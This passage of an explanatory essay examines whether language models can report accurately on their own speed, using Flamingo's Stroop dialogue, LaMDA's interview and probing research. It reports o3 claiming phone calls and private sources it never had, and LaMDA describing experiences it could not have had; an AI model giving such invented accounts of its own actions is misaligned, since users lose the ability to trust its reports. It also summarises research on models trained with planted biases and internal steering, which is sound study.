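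The same formula shows why this limit need not be fixed. If training raised the instruction's score from 3 to 6, it would keep 91 percent of the weight against forty competitors. Patel accepts that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, and says his team is "not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He would count such an improvement as skill at one task, not general control. That distinction may matter for psychology, but Flamingo's claim was about this one task. The weaker interference in CogBattery's larger models also suggests that size or training matters considerably within the same basic design. Patel's results are good evidence that the models he tested had this weakness, but much weaker evidence that every transformer must have it.

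### Newer models and the use of code

Readers on Reddit objected that the study's main results came from outdated models. Patel and colleagues had posted their early abstract in January 2025, and both companies had replaced the models by the time the press covered the published paper about seventeen months later. The team ran a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding only "slight" improvements, and PNAS Nexus describes the results as similar to the earlier ones. This answers part of the objection, but those models are now also more than a year old. The text tests in *CogBattery* and *Logical subspace in LLMs* are from 2026, but neither repeats the long lists of coloured words in images, where the failures were worst.

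In its "Thinking" mode, GPT-5 can write and run a program that measures the colours in the image, and when it does, it makes no mistakes. The program doesn't read the word, so the word can't interfere. According to Dolan, some models used code only some of the time, so the same model could fail a list on one attempt and get it all right on the next.

Patel considers both code and written-out reasoning ways of avoiding the test, like blurring your vision so you can't read the word. He is right if the aim is to measure executive control. But if the question is whether a system makes more mistakes when word and colour conflict, only its answers matter, and a system that reliably uses code doesn't make more mistakes on those words. It does take longer to answer, because it has to write the program first.

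### What follows for Flamingo

A model with severe interference could still give two correct answers. If it got 55.5 percent of conflicting items right, the average in CogBattery, it would get two in a row right 31 percent of the time. DeepMind also selected the dialogue it printed. Sixty conflicting images without a mistake would be more persuasive, since a model with an error rate of 5 percent would do that only about one time in twenty. The experimenter would also need a baseline, which the demonstration lacked.

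But the failures of later models don't show that Flamingo was affected. GPT-4o and Claude did badly on long lists, whereas Flamingo saw one word at a time, and on lists that short the later models' accuracy fell only slightly. Writing the word first may have helped Flamingo by giving the word its own place in the answer, or hurt it by putting the misleading colour into the text as well as the picture. The other models' results make it unsafe to assume that a machine is immune, but Flamingo's own accuracy on conflicting words is unknown.

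## Where does such an answer come from?

The conversation contained no information about how Flamingo handles conflicting words, yet the model produced a flat denial that they affect it. In a 2022 online discussion of the dialogue, one reader was puzzled by this because the model was trained to continue text as a person would, and a person who has just explained that humans are slower on the test would normally add that he is slower too. The reader wondered whether something in the conversation, perhaps the question about "humans", implied that an AI or an alien was answering. The printed dialogue didn't settle this, because it shows icons in place of the speaker names that the model received. Someone replied that an appendix of the paper gives the names, and the reader agreed that this explained the answer.

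### What the model read first

The appendix contains Flamingo's hidden prompt, the text placed before the conversation and left out of the printed dialogue. The prompt describes "a conversation between a human, User, and an intelligent visual AI, Flamingo", in which User sends images and Flamingo describes them. In the short script that follows, User sends pictures of a cat, people at dinner and a graph. Flamingo's scripted lines call the cat a tiny kitten, remark that the diners are having a great time and identify the type of graph. When User asks what the diners are celebrating, the scripted reply is that it might be a successful project or a birthday.

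None of these lines is about Flamingo itself, so the model did not copy its denial from the prompt. But the prompt explicitly presents the speaker as an AI talking to a human. It also sets a manner of speaking. Flamingo's lines are cheerful and direct, and it guesses even at the question that nobody could answer from the picture, so a reply such as "I don't know, I have never timed myself" would have been out of character.

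Alayrac and colleagues saw that a few sample lines can strongly steer the model. When they gave it a task with one written example and no example picture, its outputs were too similar to that example, so they used two examples. The hidden prompt matters even more in the dialogues, because Flamingo had no other preparation for conversation. Each time the user finished a line, the model continued a script in which the next speaker was Flamingo, the intelligent visual AI.

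### How the cues add up

We can describe the effect of these cues with a little probability. Suppose that the text leaves it open whether the next speaker is a machine or a person. The probability of a denial is then

$$P(\text{denial}) = P(\text{machine})\,P(\text{denial} \mid \text{machine}) + P(\text{person})\,P(\text{denial} \mid \text{person})$$

The model need not carry out this calculation in any recognisable form, but its output should behave roughly as if it did, because training rewards it for matching what different kinds of speaker write. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that machines in the training text deny a human weakness 80 percent of the time when asked about it, and people deny it 5 percent of the time. If there were no hidden prompt, and the conversation so far made a machine speaker only 10 percent likely, the probability of a denial would be 12.5 percent.

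The user then asks how "humans" perform. People talking among themselves more often say "people" or "we", so the word suggests that the listener is something else. If the question is ten times as likely when the listener is a machine, the probability that a machine is replying rises from 10 to 53 percent, and the probability of a denial rises to 44 percent. The hidden prompt is much stronger evidence because it contains the statement that Flamingo is an AI. If the probability of a machine is then 99 percent, the probability of a denial is 79 percent.

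The word "humans" still matters after the prompt has established who is speaking. Flamingo's previous line attributes the slowness to humans as a group, and the user's "How about you?" then invites a comparison from someone outside that group. A writer who scripts that question usually intends a contrast. The user's earlier "Well done!" also favours a speaker who copes well with the test. These cues would raise the 80 percent figure itself, but we don't know by how much.

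In 2022, a model could have learned how an AI talks from plenty of fiction and journalism about intelligent machines, but from far less conversational text produced by language models. The machines in that writing are often free of human failings, and many of them could have said "I am not affected by this difference." A more recent model will have been trained on many replies by earlier chatbots, so its claims about speed may come partly from those replies.

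The wording of the denial also depends on the conversation. "This difference" refers to the end of Flamingo's previous line, which used "the color of the word" for both of the things that differ. The denial repeats this faulty comparison without correcting it. People refer back to garbled sentences too, so this proves little, but we would expect it if the content came from the conversation and not from any measurement.

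Greedy decoding may have made the answer look firmer than it was. "I am" could begin either a denial or an admission, so the third word probably decided which it would be. Suppose the model gave "not" a probability of 0.35, "also" 0.30 and "slower" 0.25. The program would print the denial, although 55 percent of the probability was on words that led to an admission. It would also print the same sentence whenever someone repeated the exact conversation, so a hundred identical denials would be no better evidence than one.

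### The relabelling test

This explanation is plausible, but the prompt shows only that the cues were there, not how much each one contributed. An experimenter could find out by relabelling the speaker. She would replace "an intelligent visual AI, Flamingo" with, say, "an observant young woman, Florence", change the name throughout and keep everything else. The model would then assign a probability to each of two fixed answers, "I am not affected by this difference" and "I am slower too", under both labels. The effect of the label is

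$$E = \left[\log \frac{p(\text{denial})}{p(\text{admission})}\right]_{\text{AI}} - \left[\log \frac{p(\text{denial})}{p(\text{admission})}\right]_{\text{person}}$$

Comparing the raw probabilities under one label would be misleading, because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. The same two sentences appear under both labels, so this bias largely cancels. If the denial is eight times as probable as the admission under the AI label and a quarter as probable under the woman label, relabelling changes the ratio by a factor of 32, and $E$ is about 3.5.

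A large effect would be strong evidence against introspection. The model has the same parameters under both labels, receives the same images and does almost the same arithmetic, so its speed cannot explain why the answer changes. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because Flamingo might have learned to follow "How about you?" with a denial whoever is speaking, or the word "humans" might be enough to imply a machine. The experimenter could test these explanations by also changing "humans" to "people" and removing "Well done!", one at a time and then together.

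Alayrac and colleagues used the same hidden prompt for all the dialogues they printed, so those dialogues don't allow this comparison. Two related experiments show that a speaker's label can change what a model writes. The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes one in which researchers added information to a model's training text about an imaginary language model called Pangolin, which answers in German even when the question is in English. When the researchers later gave the trained model a script in which the next speaker was "Pangolin", it answered in German.

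Nothing about the model's own workings had made German the natural choice. Rethink Priorities argues that the model was predicting what would follow the label, and could do this without identifying itself as Pangolin. If someone wrongly told you that you raise your voice at the end of questions, you would have no reason to start doing it, but you might well tell an actor playing you to do it. The same reasoning applies to Flamingo's denial, except that nobody planted a description of how Flamingo handles the Stroop test. The model would have had to fill that in from training text about AIs in general.

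The other experiment examined a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on invented documents that attributed a set of biases to AI systems, then rewarded it for showing some of them. The model also showed the rest, which it had only read about. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) later found a feature in this model (a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept) that represented the biases. The feature was active on all 100 short questions and statements they tested when the text was laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. When they removed the layout and kept the words, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which happened to relate to one of the biases.

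This comes closer to the relabelling test, because the question stays the same and only the signs of who is speaking change. It suggests that the assistant's label can lead the model to draw on a whole description of how such assistants behave, including parts it has only read about. Neither experiment involved a claim about speed, so the size of the effect on a sentence like Flamingo's has not yet been measured.

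### Assistants that learn to describe themselves

Flamingo got its character from a few lines of text. Developers of today's assistants still use a hidden prompt, usually called a system prompt, but they also train the character into the model. The training uses example conversations, in which the assistant's lines may describe what it is and what it can do, and ratings of its replies by people or other models. Many developers also write guidelines on how the assistant should behave, which can determine what the examples contain and what the raters reward.

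Ratings are a poor way to teach a model to report on its own processing. ZDNet's *Sentient?* describes how Google used them for LaMDA, a conversational language model it introduced in 2021. In 9,000 chats, paid workers marked the model's candidate replies as correct or incorrect. A worker can check a claim about the height of a mountain, and might compare "That question took me a moment" with the wait. But if the model says the question felt easy, the worker can only judge whether that sounds reasonable. The training then rewards reasonable-sounding descriptions, whether or not they are true.

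Explicit rules can make speed claims more accurate without giving the model better access to its speed. For example, an assistant might tend to end its replies with "I'll keep working on this and get back to you tomorrow", in a product where it does nothing until the user writes again. If the developer has raters mark such promises down, the assistant will stop making them. It will then describe how it works more accurately, but only because the developer knew how the product worked and used training to replace a false learned answer with a true one.

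A claim can also shape later claims in the same conversation. Rethink Priorities points out that a model processes its own earlier lines as text to continue, just as it does the user's. Developers can also insert assistant lines that the model never wrote. If an earlier assistant line is "I answered that instantly", the model is likely to stay consistent with it. Asking the same assistant twice in one conversation is therefore not an independent check, because the second answer is based partly on the first.

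### LaMDA on time

LaMDA produced some of the best-known claims by a language model about its experience of time. In March 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine and a collaborator interviewed it about whether it was sentient, and Lemoine shared the interview with colleagues in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). When the collaborator asked, "How does an AI experience time?", LaMDA replied, "Time is variable to an AI and has no fixed rate", and added that the rate depends on what the AI is doing and can be "accelerated and slowed down at will".

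Part of this could describe latency. A longer answer takes more time, and so does consulting outside sources, which LaMDA could do. The words "at will" are much harder to defend. According to ZDNet, LaMDA was a standard transformer with 64 layers and 137 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, each token takes about 274 billion operations, whatever the text is about. Google's engineers could give LaMDA faster hardware, but the closest it could come to slowing itself down was to write more words.

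The collaborator asked about "an AI" rather than about LaMDA, and the answer is also in the third person. Any science fiction writer could have written it. ZDNet, which annotated the transcript, suspected that it came from "yet another AI novel", but didn't name one, so this is a guess based on style. ZDNet also complained that the interviewers never asked what the sentence meant. They could have asked for an example of time speeding up and compared it with the server's records, which would have been more informative than asking another question about feelings.

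Two of LaMDA's other remarks about time contradict each other. When Lemoine asks whether it gets lonely, it replies that it sometimes goes "days without talking to anyone". Shortly afterwards, he asks whether it has any feelings that humans don't have. LaMDA answers that humans become lonely after days of separation, but says of itself, "I don't have that separation". This second answer, like the one in the Flamingo dialogue, gives the contrast with humans that the question suggested.

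The contradiction may be less direct than it looks. Lemoine explains that the interview combines nine conversations, four of his own and five of his collaborator's, and that he changed the order of some exchanges. The question about feelings that humans lack is marked "[edited]", which he used mostly where he had joined text from different conversations, so the two remarks may come from different chats. In his preface to the published version, he says that he and his collaborator edited their own prompts but never LaMDA's responses, though according to the original memo he sometimes joined several responses into one. The question about how an AI experiences time is not marked as edited, so its wording is presumably original.

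Even if the remarks came from different chats, the one about days alone doesn't fit how the system works. A language model computes when a request arrives. As Rethink Priorities explains, a typical service spreads requests over many servers, so two messages in the same conversation may go to different machines. Between messages, no part of the system is waiting for that user, and the same model is probably answering other people. LaMDA's statement that it sits quietly for a while every day has the same problem. People can be alone for days or meditate each morning, and LaMDA had learned from 1.12 billion dialogues how they talk about such things.

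Lemoine himself tells LaMDA that it often describes things it can't have done, such as being in a classroom, and asks whether it realises that it is making up stories. LaMDA answers that it is trying to empathise. This apparent explanation comes from the same process as the stories, and nobody checked it against anything inside the model.

The interview also contains an ordinary claim about speed. Asked what it can do that most people can't, LaMDA replies, "I can learn new things much more quickly than other people." LaMDA seems to have been continuing a character that is part human, since "other people" counts the speaker as a person, and part machine, since it boasts of learning much faster than people do. That mix fits the start of the interview, where LaMDA introduced itself as a language model and Lemoine then told it he assumed it wanted others to know it was sentient.

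### Phone calls in eight seconds

Newer and more capable models also produce claims that suit a person better than a program. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi collects complaints about o3, the OpenAI reasoning model that took longer over the questions it got wrong in the timing study of surgical questions. When one user was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls, supposedly all within 8 seconds, to confirm information it had made up.

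The elapsed time is enough to show that this claim is false, even without knowing how o3 works. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write about 400 tokens in 8 seconds, which is plenty for a story about phone calls, but hardly anyone could complete even one call in that time. Although the sentence is false of o3, it is what a conscientious human assistant would say after phoning a café to check its menu, as such an assistant might well do.

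Another user asked o3 what fraction of alternate candidates for a Fulbright scholarship end up receiving one. Its answer was about one third, and when he asked for its sources, it included private chats and in-person question sessions in the list. Again, a well-informed person might have picked up such a figure in these places. We can't tell from a collection of complaints how often o3 does this, because people rarely post about answers without invented experiences. But the complaints do show that the problem persisted after LaMDA, in a model that its developer had trained extensively to solve problems correctly.

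### Dialogue as role-play

These cases share a pattern that *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) tries to capture by describing dialogue as role-play. The hidden prompt introduces a character and gives a sample of how it talks. The model continues the script with whatever that character would plausibly say. The conversation then adds to the description of the character and can overwrite it, so a user can draw out a quite different character from the one the developers intended.

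Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an actor is helpful but too simple. An actor knows who the character is before the play begins, but a language model never has to settle on one. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object for the user to guess doesn't normally pick one at the start. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the model as maintaining many possible characters at once, with each new line ruling some out.

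The same trick would be informative about a speed claim. An experimenter could use random sampling instead of greedy decoding and generate the reply to "How about you?" a hundred times from the same point. If 60 replies deny the effect and 40 admit it, then neither the preceding conversation nor a settled fact about the model's speed determined the answer. Agreement among all 100 would be less informative, because a strong enough cue in the prompt would also produce it.

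On this view, a false speed claim is neither a lie nor an honest error. Shanahan and colleagues write that a person might say something false because they believe it, because they intend to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. They argue that only the last reason applies literally to a dialogue model, because the model has no beliefs or intentions, although it can play a character who has them. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that the model has no authentic voice beneath the characters it plays.

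The account suits Flamingo particularly well, because Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on models without further training for conversation, and DeepMind turned Flamingo into a dialogue partner using only a prompt. It is less clear how far the account extends to an assistant whose character its developers have reinforced through long training, since such an assistant may keep much the same character across conversations. Even LaMDA's personas had some properties that seemed stable between conversations, Lemoine reports, though others varied. He accepted that the system generates personas, and asked whether each might be sentient. So agreeing that a model plays characters doesn't by itself settle what to conclude about the model.

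A claim learned from training text can also be out of date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Asked for the current champions, it names France, the 2018 winners, as a well-informed person would have done before the final. Similarly, if most of the text about AI assistants describes models that answer at once, a reasoning model trained on it might claim to answer instantly even though the user waits a minute while it generates reasoning tokens.

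### Can a character report accurately on its own system?

The role-play account explains why a model produces one sentence rather than another, but it doesn't follow that the sentence is false. A model playing a knowledgeable assistant will give Paris as the capital of France because such an assistant would, and the answer is still true. The character may also resemble the system that produces it. Flamingo's prompt described an AI that looks at pictures, and Flamingo was one. An actor who plays himself can draw on his real memories, and a model might be able to do something similar.

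The account allows that an internal state could in principle influence the character's words, because the network that produces those words is also the network whose processing they describe. Rethink Priorities considers whether a model might work like a method actor, predicting what a character will say by taking on the character's point of view, but finds no obvious reason to expect this. A model could produce the lines without its internal state influencing them, just as someone writing a script about herself can make her character say anything without consulting her own feelings.

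Rethink Priorities mentions, for example, that language models are bad at counting the tokens in a text, although they receive every text as tokens. A token count would seem to be one of the easiest facts for a model to report about its own processing. Models may fail because they cannot count their tokens, or because they have no reason to assume that the assistant in the script divides text into tokens as they do. Only the first would be a lack of access, while the second would be a failure to connect the character with the system, which training might repair.

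Flamingo's training included very little that could create such a connection. The text that Chinchilla learned from was written before Flamingo existed, and nobody adjusted the model by checking statements about Flamingo's speed against its actual speed. If an internal state did influence the denial, that influence would have been a by-product of training for something else.

The developers of an assistant can time their system and reward it for claims that match the measurements. This might teach the model to use some internal signal, if there is one, or it might just teach it the right figures. Most people who know their blood group read it in a medical record and can't sense it, but they are still right about themselves. A model that had memorised its typical response time would be right in the same way, until the developers moved it to faster hardware.

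For Flamingo, introspection is the least likely of the three origins, and a learned answer is the simplest explanation. But Flamingo could also have inferred its answer from the label "AI", because Chinchilla may well have read that neural networks do a fixed amount of work per token. A learned answer and a self-inference are hard to tell apart as long as the popular image of machines and the engineering facts lead to the same reply. An experimenter could separate them by changing the hidden prompt to introduce Flamingo as "a visual AI that faithfully simulates a human brain". A learned answer based on the popular image of machines would still tend to be a denial, whereas a self-inference from the new description would be that conflicting words should slow this AI down too.

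## Could a model sense its own speed?

A model could introspect on its speed only if something inside it varied with that speed. Nothing inside an ordinary language model varies with clock speed. It does have internal states that vary with the length and difficulty of its work, and researchers can read some of them, but it is much less clear whether a model uses those states when it describes itself.

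### The same text at two speeds

A model's probabilities for the next token depend only on its weights and its input. If one server runs a model at 20 tokens a second and another runs the same model at 200, both do the same arithmetic when given the same text and get the same probabilities. If the user asks "How long did that take you?", the answer "About three seconds" is equally probable on both servers.

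In practice, the results can differ slightly because computers round numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one gets the higher probability. But the rounding depends on the chips and the software, and nothing in training would teach a model to associate one pattern of rounding with quick replies.

Providers sell faster access to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation for developers, its fast mode "runs the same model with a faster inference configuration" and produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the same increase. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips up to 14 times as fast as usual, at up to 750 tokens a second. If both figures hold at once, the usual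 speed is about 54 tokens a second, so a 3,000-token reply takes about 56 seconds at the usual speed and 4 seconds in Ultrafast mode.

No single time estimate can fit both cases. The best compromise, about 15 seconds, is too short by a factor of almost four for one user and too long by the same factor for the other. Better general knowledge would not help, because the two conversations are identical. The argument assumes that the model is the same in both cases. If a provider made the model faster by compressing its weights or skipping layers, the probabilities would change too, but the model would still need to learn what the change meant.

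Users can even change the speed in the middle of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, a programming assistant, the new speed applies from the next turn. Each mode has its own cache of intermediate results from the conversation, so after a switch the system has to reread part or all of the conversation. Suppose a model has spent a minute writing a long answer and the user then switches modes. The server reads the answer back in parallel, in a small fraction of that time, and the model's internal states are the same as when it wrote the answer.

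A language model's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so reading a text gives the same states as writing it. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) rely on this equivalence to record models' internal states. They let each model write its replies, then run each finished text through it in one pass. Because the states are the same either way, a model has no internal record of how long it took to write something.

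### Clocks, prompts and training records

The argument fails if the input includes the time, which developers can easily arrange. According to Garikaparthi, the information a language model can have as it generates text includes the current timestamp and typical human task durations, but not its own inference speed or the elapsed time.

If the software adds the time to each user message, the model can work out an upper limit on how long its reply took. For example, if one message arrives at 14:03:10 and the next at 14:04:00, the reply took at most 50 seconds. That interval includes the time the user spent reading and typing, so a timestamp at the end of the reply would give a more accurate estimate. A model with access to a clock program can also check the time before and after a task and subtract, although it gets no new time information between the two checks. In both cases the model reads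 the time from text, much as a person reads a watch, rather than introspecting. Anyone with the full transcript could do the same subtraction.

The text can also contain less obvious clues about time. A user may write "That was quick!", or a program may cut off the reasoning after ten seconds, so that a slower server produces a shorter text. In principle, a model could infer something about its speed from either clue, but again it would be inferring this only from the text.

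A system prompt could also include the model's speed, though this, like a clock, would supply only ordinary information. A model that reads "You run at 50 tokens a second" can estimate that 1,500 tokens took it 30 seconds. But the prompt may be out of date. OpenAI may process some fast-mode requests at standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly, and Claude Code drops back to standard speed when a user reaches the fast-mode limit. OpenAI's service reports the change to the developer's program, and Claude Code turns an icon grey. If the system prompt still described the model as running in fast mode, the model would probably claim to be fast while it ran slowly.

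Training on records of past durations is a more complicated case. Garikaparthi suggests that researchers explore training with explicit timing signals. The model might only memorise typical times, or it might learn to estimate internally how long its reply will be and convert that length into seconds. The length estimate could then be introspective, but the conversion rate would still come from the records.

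### How later tokens reach earlier computation

A model cannot sense clock time, but it could in principle sense its position in the text, how much reasoning it has written, how uncertain it was, and how early in the layers an answer settled. Anyone with the complete text, including the reasoning tokens, can count the first two, so a model could report them correctly without introspection, even if it uses an internal signal to do so. The text does not show how uncertain the model was or how early the answer settled. For example, if a model wrote "Springfield" after giving "Chicago" nearly the same probability, the text contains only "Springfield".

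Later tokens can nevertheless reach that earlier contest through attention. At every layer, the model turns the internal state $h_i$ of each token $i$ into two further lists of numbers, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the program stores both in the cache:

$$k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of the layer's weights. When a later token reaches the same layer, attention uses the stored keys to set an attention weight $w_i$ for each earlier token, and the later token receives the sum $\sum_i w_i v_i$.

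Suppose "Chicago" is the leading answer up to layer 50 of an 80-layer model, and "Springfield" then overtakes it. The states in the middle layers still reflect Chicago's lead, and the keys and values computed from them stay in the cache. If the user now asks "Were you tempted by another answer?", the model can draw on those keys and values as it replies. If they lead it to write "Yes, Chicago", the report is introspective, because it comes from the competition between the two answers and not from the word "Springfield" or from knowledge of common mistakes.

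The route is limited because a layer can read only what earlier tokens had computed before that layer. Later tokens can use a result from layer 75 only from layer 76 onward, which leaves five layers to turn it into words. The program never stores the final probabilities in the cache, and adds only the chosen token to the text.

Flamingo also had such a route. Its two colour answers came earlier in the same text, so their keys and values were available when it wrote "I am not affected by this difference." Interference between the word and the ink colour could have changed those keys and values, but a delay could not, because they are results of arithmetic and contain nothing about when the arithmetic took place. Introspection might therefore have informed the claim if it was about processing, but not if it was about latency.

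### Length written and length planned

Researchers look for internal signals with probes. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity from a model's internal state. The researcher fits it on some examples and tests it on others. A linear probe is only a weighted sum:

$$\hat{r} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $\hat{r}$ is the predicted quantity, and fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$. The formula is too simple to compute much, so if it predicts well, the information must already be present in $h$ in an accessible form.

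A model's early layers carry information about how much it has written so far. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the output of the second layer's attention step correlated strongly with the number of tokens written. Certain individual units carried much of this information, and scaling them changed the length of the output. *LARFT* (2026) used probes to predict the final length of a reply from its first and last tokens. Probes on the last token, when the reply was complete, worked in the shallow layers, while probes on the first token were almost useless there and began to work only around layer 10. Predicting how long a reply will be seems to take more processing than tracking how much has already been written.

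Merzouk and colleagues studied planned length in more detail, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted a linear probe to the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 tokens when guessing the same typical length for every reply. At 50 tokens a second, an error of 42 tokens amounts to less than a second of writing.

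Much of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models chose their tokens with some randomness. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten replies to the same problem, the lengths typically differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens, and no prediction made from the prompt alone could have a smaller typical error. But a formula that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. Some of the information the probe uses is therefore just the type of question, which an outsider could also judge.

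A second probe predicted how many tokens remained at every point in the reply. On the same problems it was off by 37 tokens, while counting down from the first estimate was off by 44. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, so in most cases the model's state gained information about the remaining length as it wrote.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they turn back to correct something. In solutions by another model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at this word, while it fell by about one at comparable points elsewhere. The model may be registering that it has more work to do, or the probe may have learned to add tokens at the word "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues say that their comparison cannot rule out the second explanation. They also excluded every reply that reached 1,024 tokens, which removed about a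 third of the replies to one set of long reasoning problems. Their results therefore don't cover the long waits that users of reasoning models notice most.

### Progress, uncertainty and difficulty

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) studied long reasoning in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They collected solutions to about 25,000 mathematics problems from each of three small reasoning models, divided every solution into ten equal parts, and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The probes were right 27 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing, and their mistakes tended to fall in nearby parts. The best probe's accuracy fell from 36 to 21 percent on solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, which they had not used for training.

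A probe can do fairly well at this task without detecting anything about the solution. If most solutions are about 5,000 tokens long, a token at position 4,500 is probably near the end. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues point out that their result may partly reflect position and typical length.

Uncertainty is a better candidate for introspection, because it is not visible in the text. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cite Zhang and others, who used a model's internal states to predict, before it had written its answer, whether its chain of reasoning would turn out correct. They also cite Xie and others, who found that provisional answers from the middle layers agree with one another more when the reasoning is correct. A model could in principle use this agreement to judge how settled its answer is.

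Probes can also predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal states, although they predict difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) compared a probe's ranking of problems by difficulty with existing difficulty scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, reached 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for programming contests, where the scores reflect human difficulty. It was 0.58 for GSM8K, where the scores came from the performance of language models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found a similar gap using the same internal states for both predictions, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

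So if a model writes "That was a hard one", the most accessible internal signal behind the remark may be an estimate of how hard people find such problems. A teacher who finds an exam question easy can likewise judge that students will struggle with it. The estimate may still help to predict a delay, since reasoning models usually write more on problems that take people longer. But the model would be judging the problem and inferring its own delay from the general premise that hard problems take more time, which would amount to self-inference.

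### From a probe to a report

A probe can extract information from a model that may not affect what the model writes about itself. Similarly, a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure with a cuff, and the pressure affects the patient's body, but most people cannot say what theirs is.

The most direct comparison of probes with models' own estimates comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They trained probes, here small neural networks, to predict the length of a reply from the model's state at the end of the prompt. They also had the models estimate the length themselves. They instructed chat models to give a number of tokens before answering, and gave models without chat training worked examples. They compared each estimate with the length of an earlier reply to the same prompt. The rank correlation was close to zero for the models without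 chat training and only slightly higher for most chat models. The probes did far better than either group.

Unfamiliarity with tokens cannot explain this result by itself. A rank correlation depends only on order, so a model that always guessed twice the true length would still score perfectly. But the comparison is unfair to the models in two other ways. Asking a model for an estimate may change the reply that follows, and Dong and colleagues measured a reply written without that request. The probe was also trained on many examples with the correct lengths, while the chat models had no such training, so the gap might reflect a lack of training rather than a lack of access.

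Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues gave their models that practice by training them to insert a percentage at intervals in their reasoning to report how far along they were. They then compared these reports with estimates from probes on the original models, taken at the same points in the same texts but with the earlier percentages removed. For solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B was off by 15.7 percentage points and the trained reports by 26.7. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were much closer, at 19.2 and 20.9. For Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three, the trained reports were the most accurate of all, with an error of 14.4 points. That version was trained with some of its earlier percentages hidden and was scored on its own solutions, so the comparison is less exact.

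Training can therefore produce progress reports about as accurate as a probe's, at least in one small model. These reports give only the proportion completed, but a user with a watch could use them to estimate the remaining wait. A report of 50 percent after 30 seconds, for example, suggests another 30 seconds.

The trained models may not have been using the signal the probes found. They might have continued the pattern of their earlier percentages, but removing those made little difference in most cases. They might also have relied on their position and the usual length of a solution. The best trained models beat estimates based on these two things on the mathematics problems as a whole, which suggests that they used something more. But such estimates often beat the trained models on a set of logic and spatial puzzles.

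An experimenter can test whether a report depends on an internal signal by changing the signal while keeping the text the same. Merzouk and colleagues changed a signal for reply length, but did not test its effect on self-reports. They took the direction their probe had found and added it to the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24, a technique known as steering. The average reply went from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, depending on the strength and sign of the change. They did not compare this with steering in random directions, so some other disturbance might have had a similar effect. They also caution that the experiment shows the direction can control length, but does not show that the model normally uses it. To test a self-report, an experimenter would steer the model in the same way and ask it how long its answer will be. If the stated figure rose and fell with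 the steering, the signal would be influencing the report.

Even that result would not show how much the signal matters in an ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined this question for a different kind of self-report in *Don't Ask*. They built probes for four states that they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and used them on eight models over 100 conversations each. At every turn, they also asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models could use these signals. But a probe reading taken before the question was significantly and positively related to the rating in only 13 combinations, where it explained an average of 2 percent of the variation in the ratings. A reading taken after the question explained 13.6 percent in the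 19 combinations where the relationship held.

The question itself changed the state, shifting the probe readings by about three standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted them by about as much. A rating that follows the state after the question may therefore reveal little about the state before it. The ratings were also not very specific. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

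The four states did not include speed or difficulty, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to speed claims. But the same problem could arise when a user asks a model whether a question slowed it down. To test whether the answer reflects the earlier processing, an experimenter should take the probe reading while the model is working on the problem, before anyone mentions speed.

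## How accurate are models when asked how long they take?

A self-timing estimate is a model's estimate of how long its own task will take or has taken. A language model's input normally doesn't show how fast the model is running, so we should expect these estimates to be guesses. The guesses could still be accurate, because a model may have learned from its training text how long programs like it usually take. Several research groups have tested this by comparing models' estimates with measured times.

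### Sixty-eight timed tasks

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, including programming, debugging, summaries, reasoning problems, essays and factual questions. The easiest was a program that prints "hello world", and one of the hardest was a regex engine, which searches text for patterns. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, while two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, ran on local graphics processors. Before each task, Garikaparthi asked the model "How long will it take you to complete this?" and requested just a number and a unit. He then measured how long the model took, which ranged from about 1 to 90 seconds depending on the model and the task.

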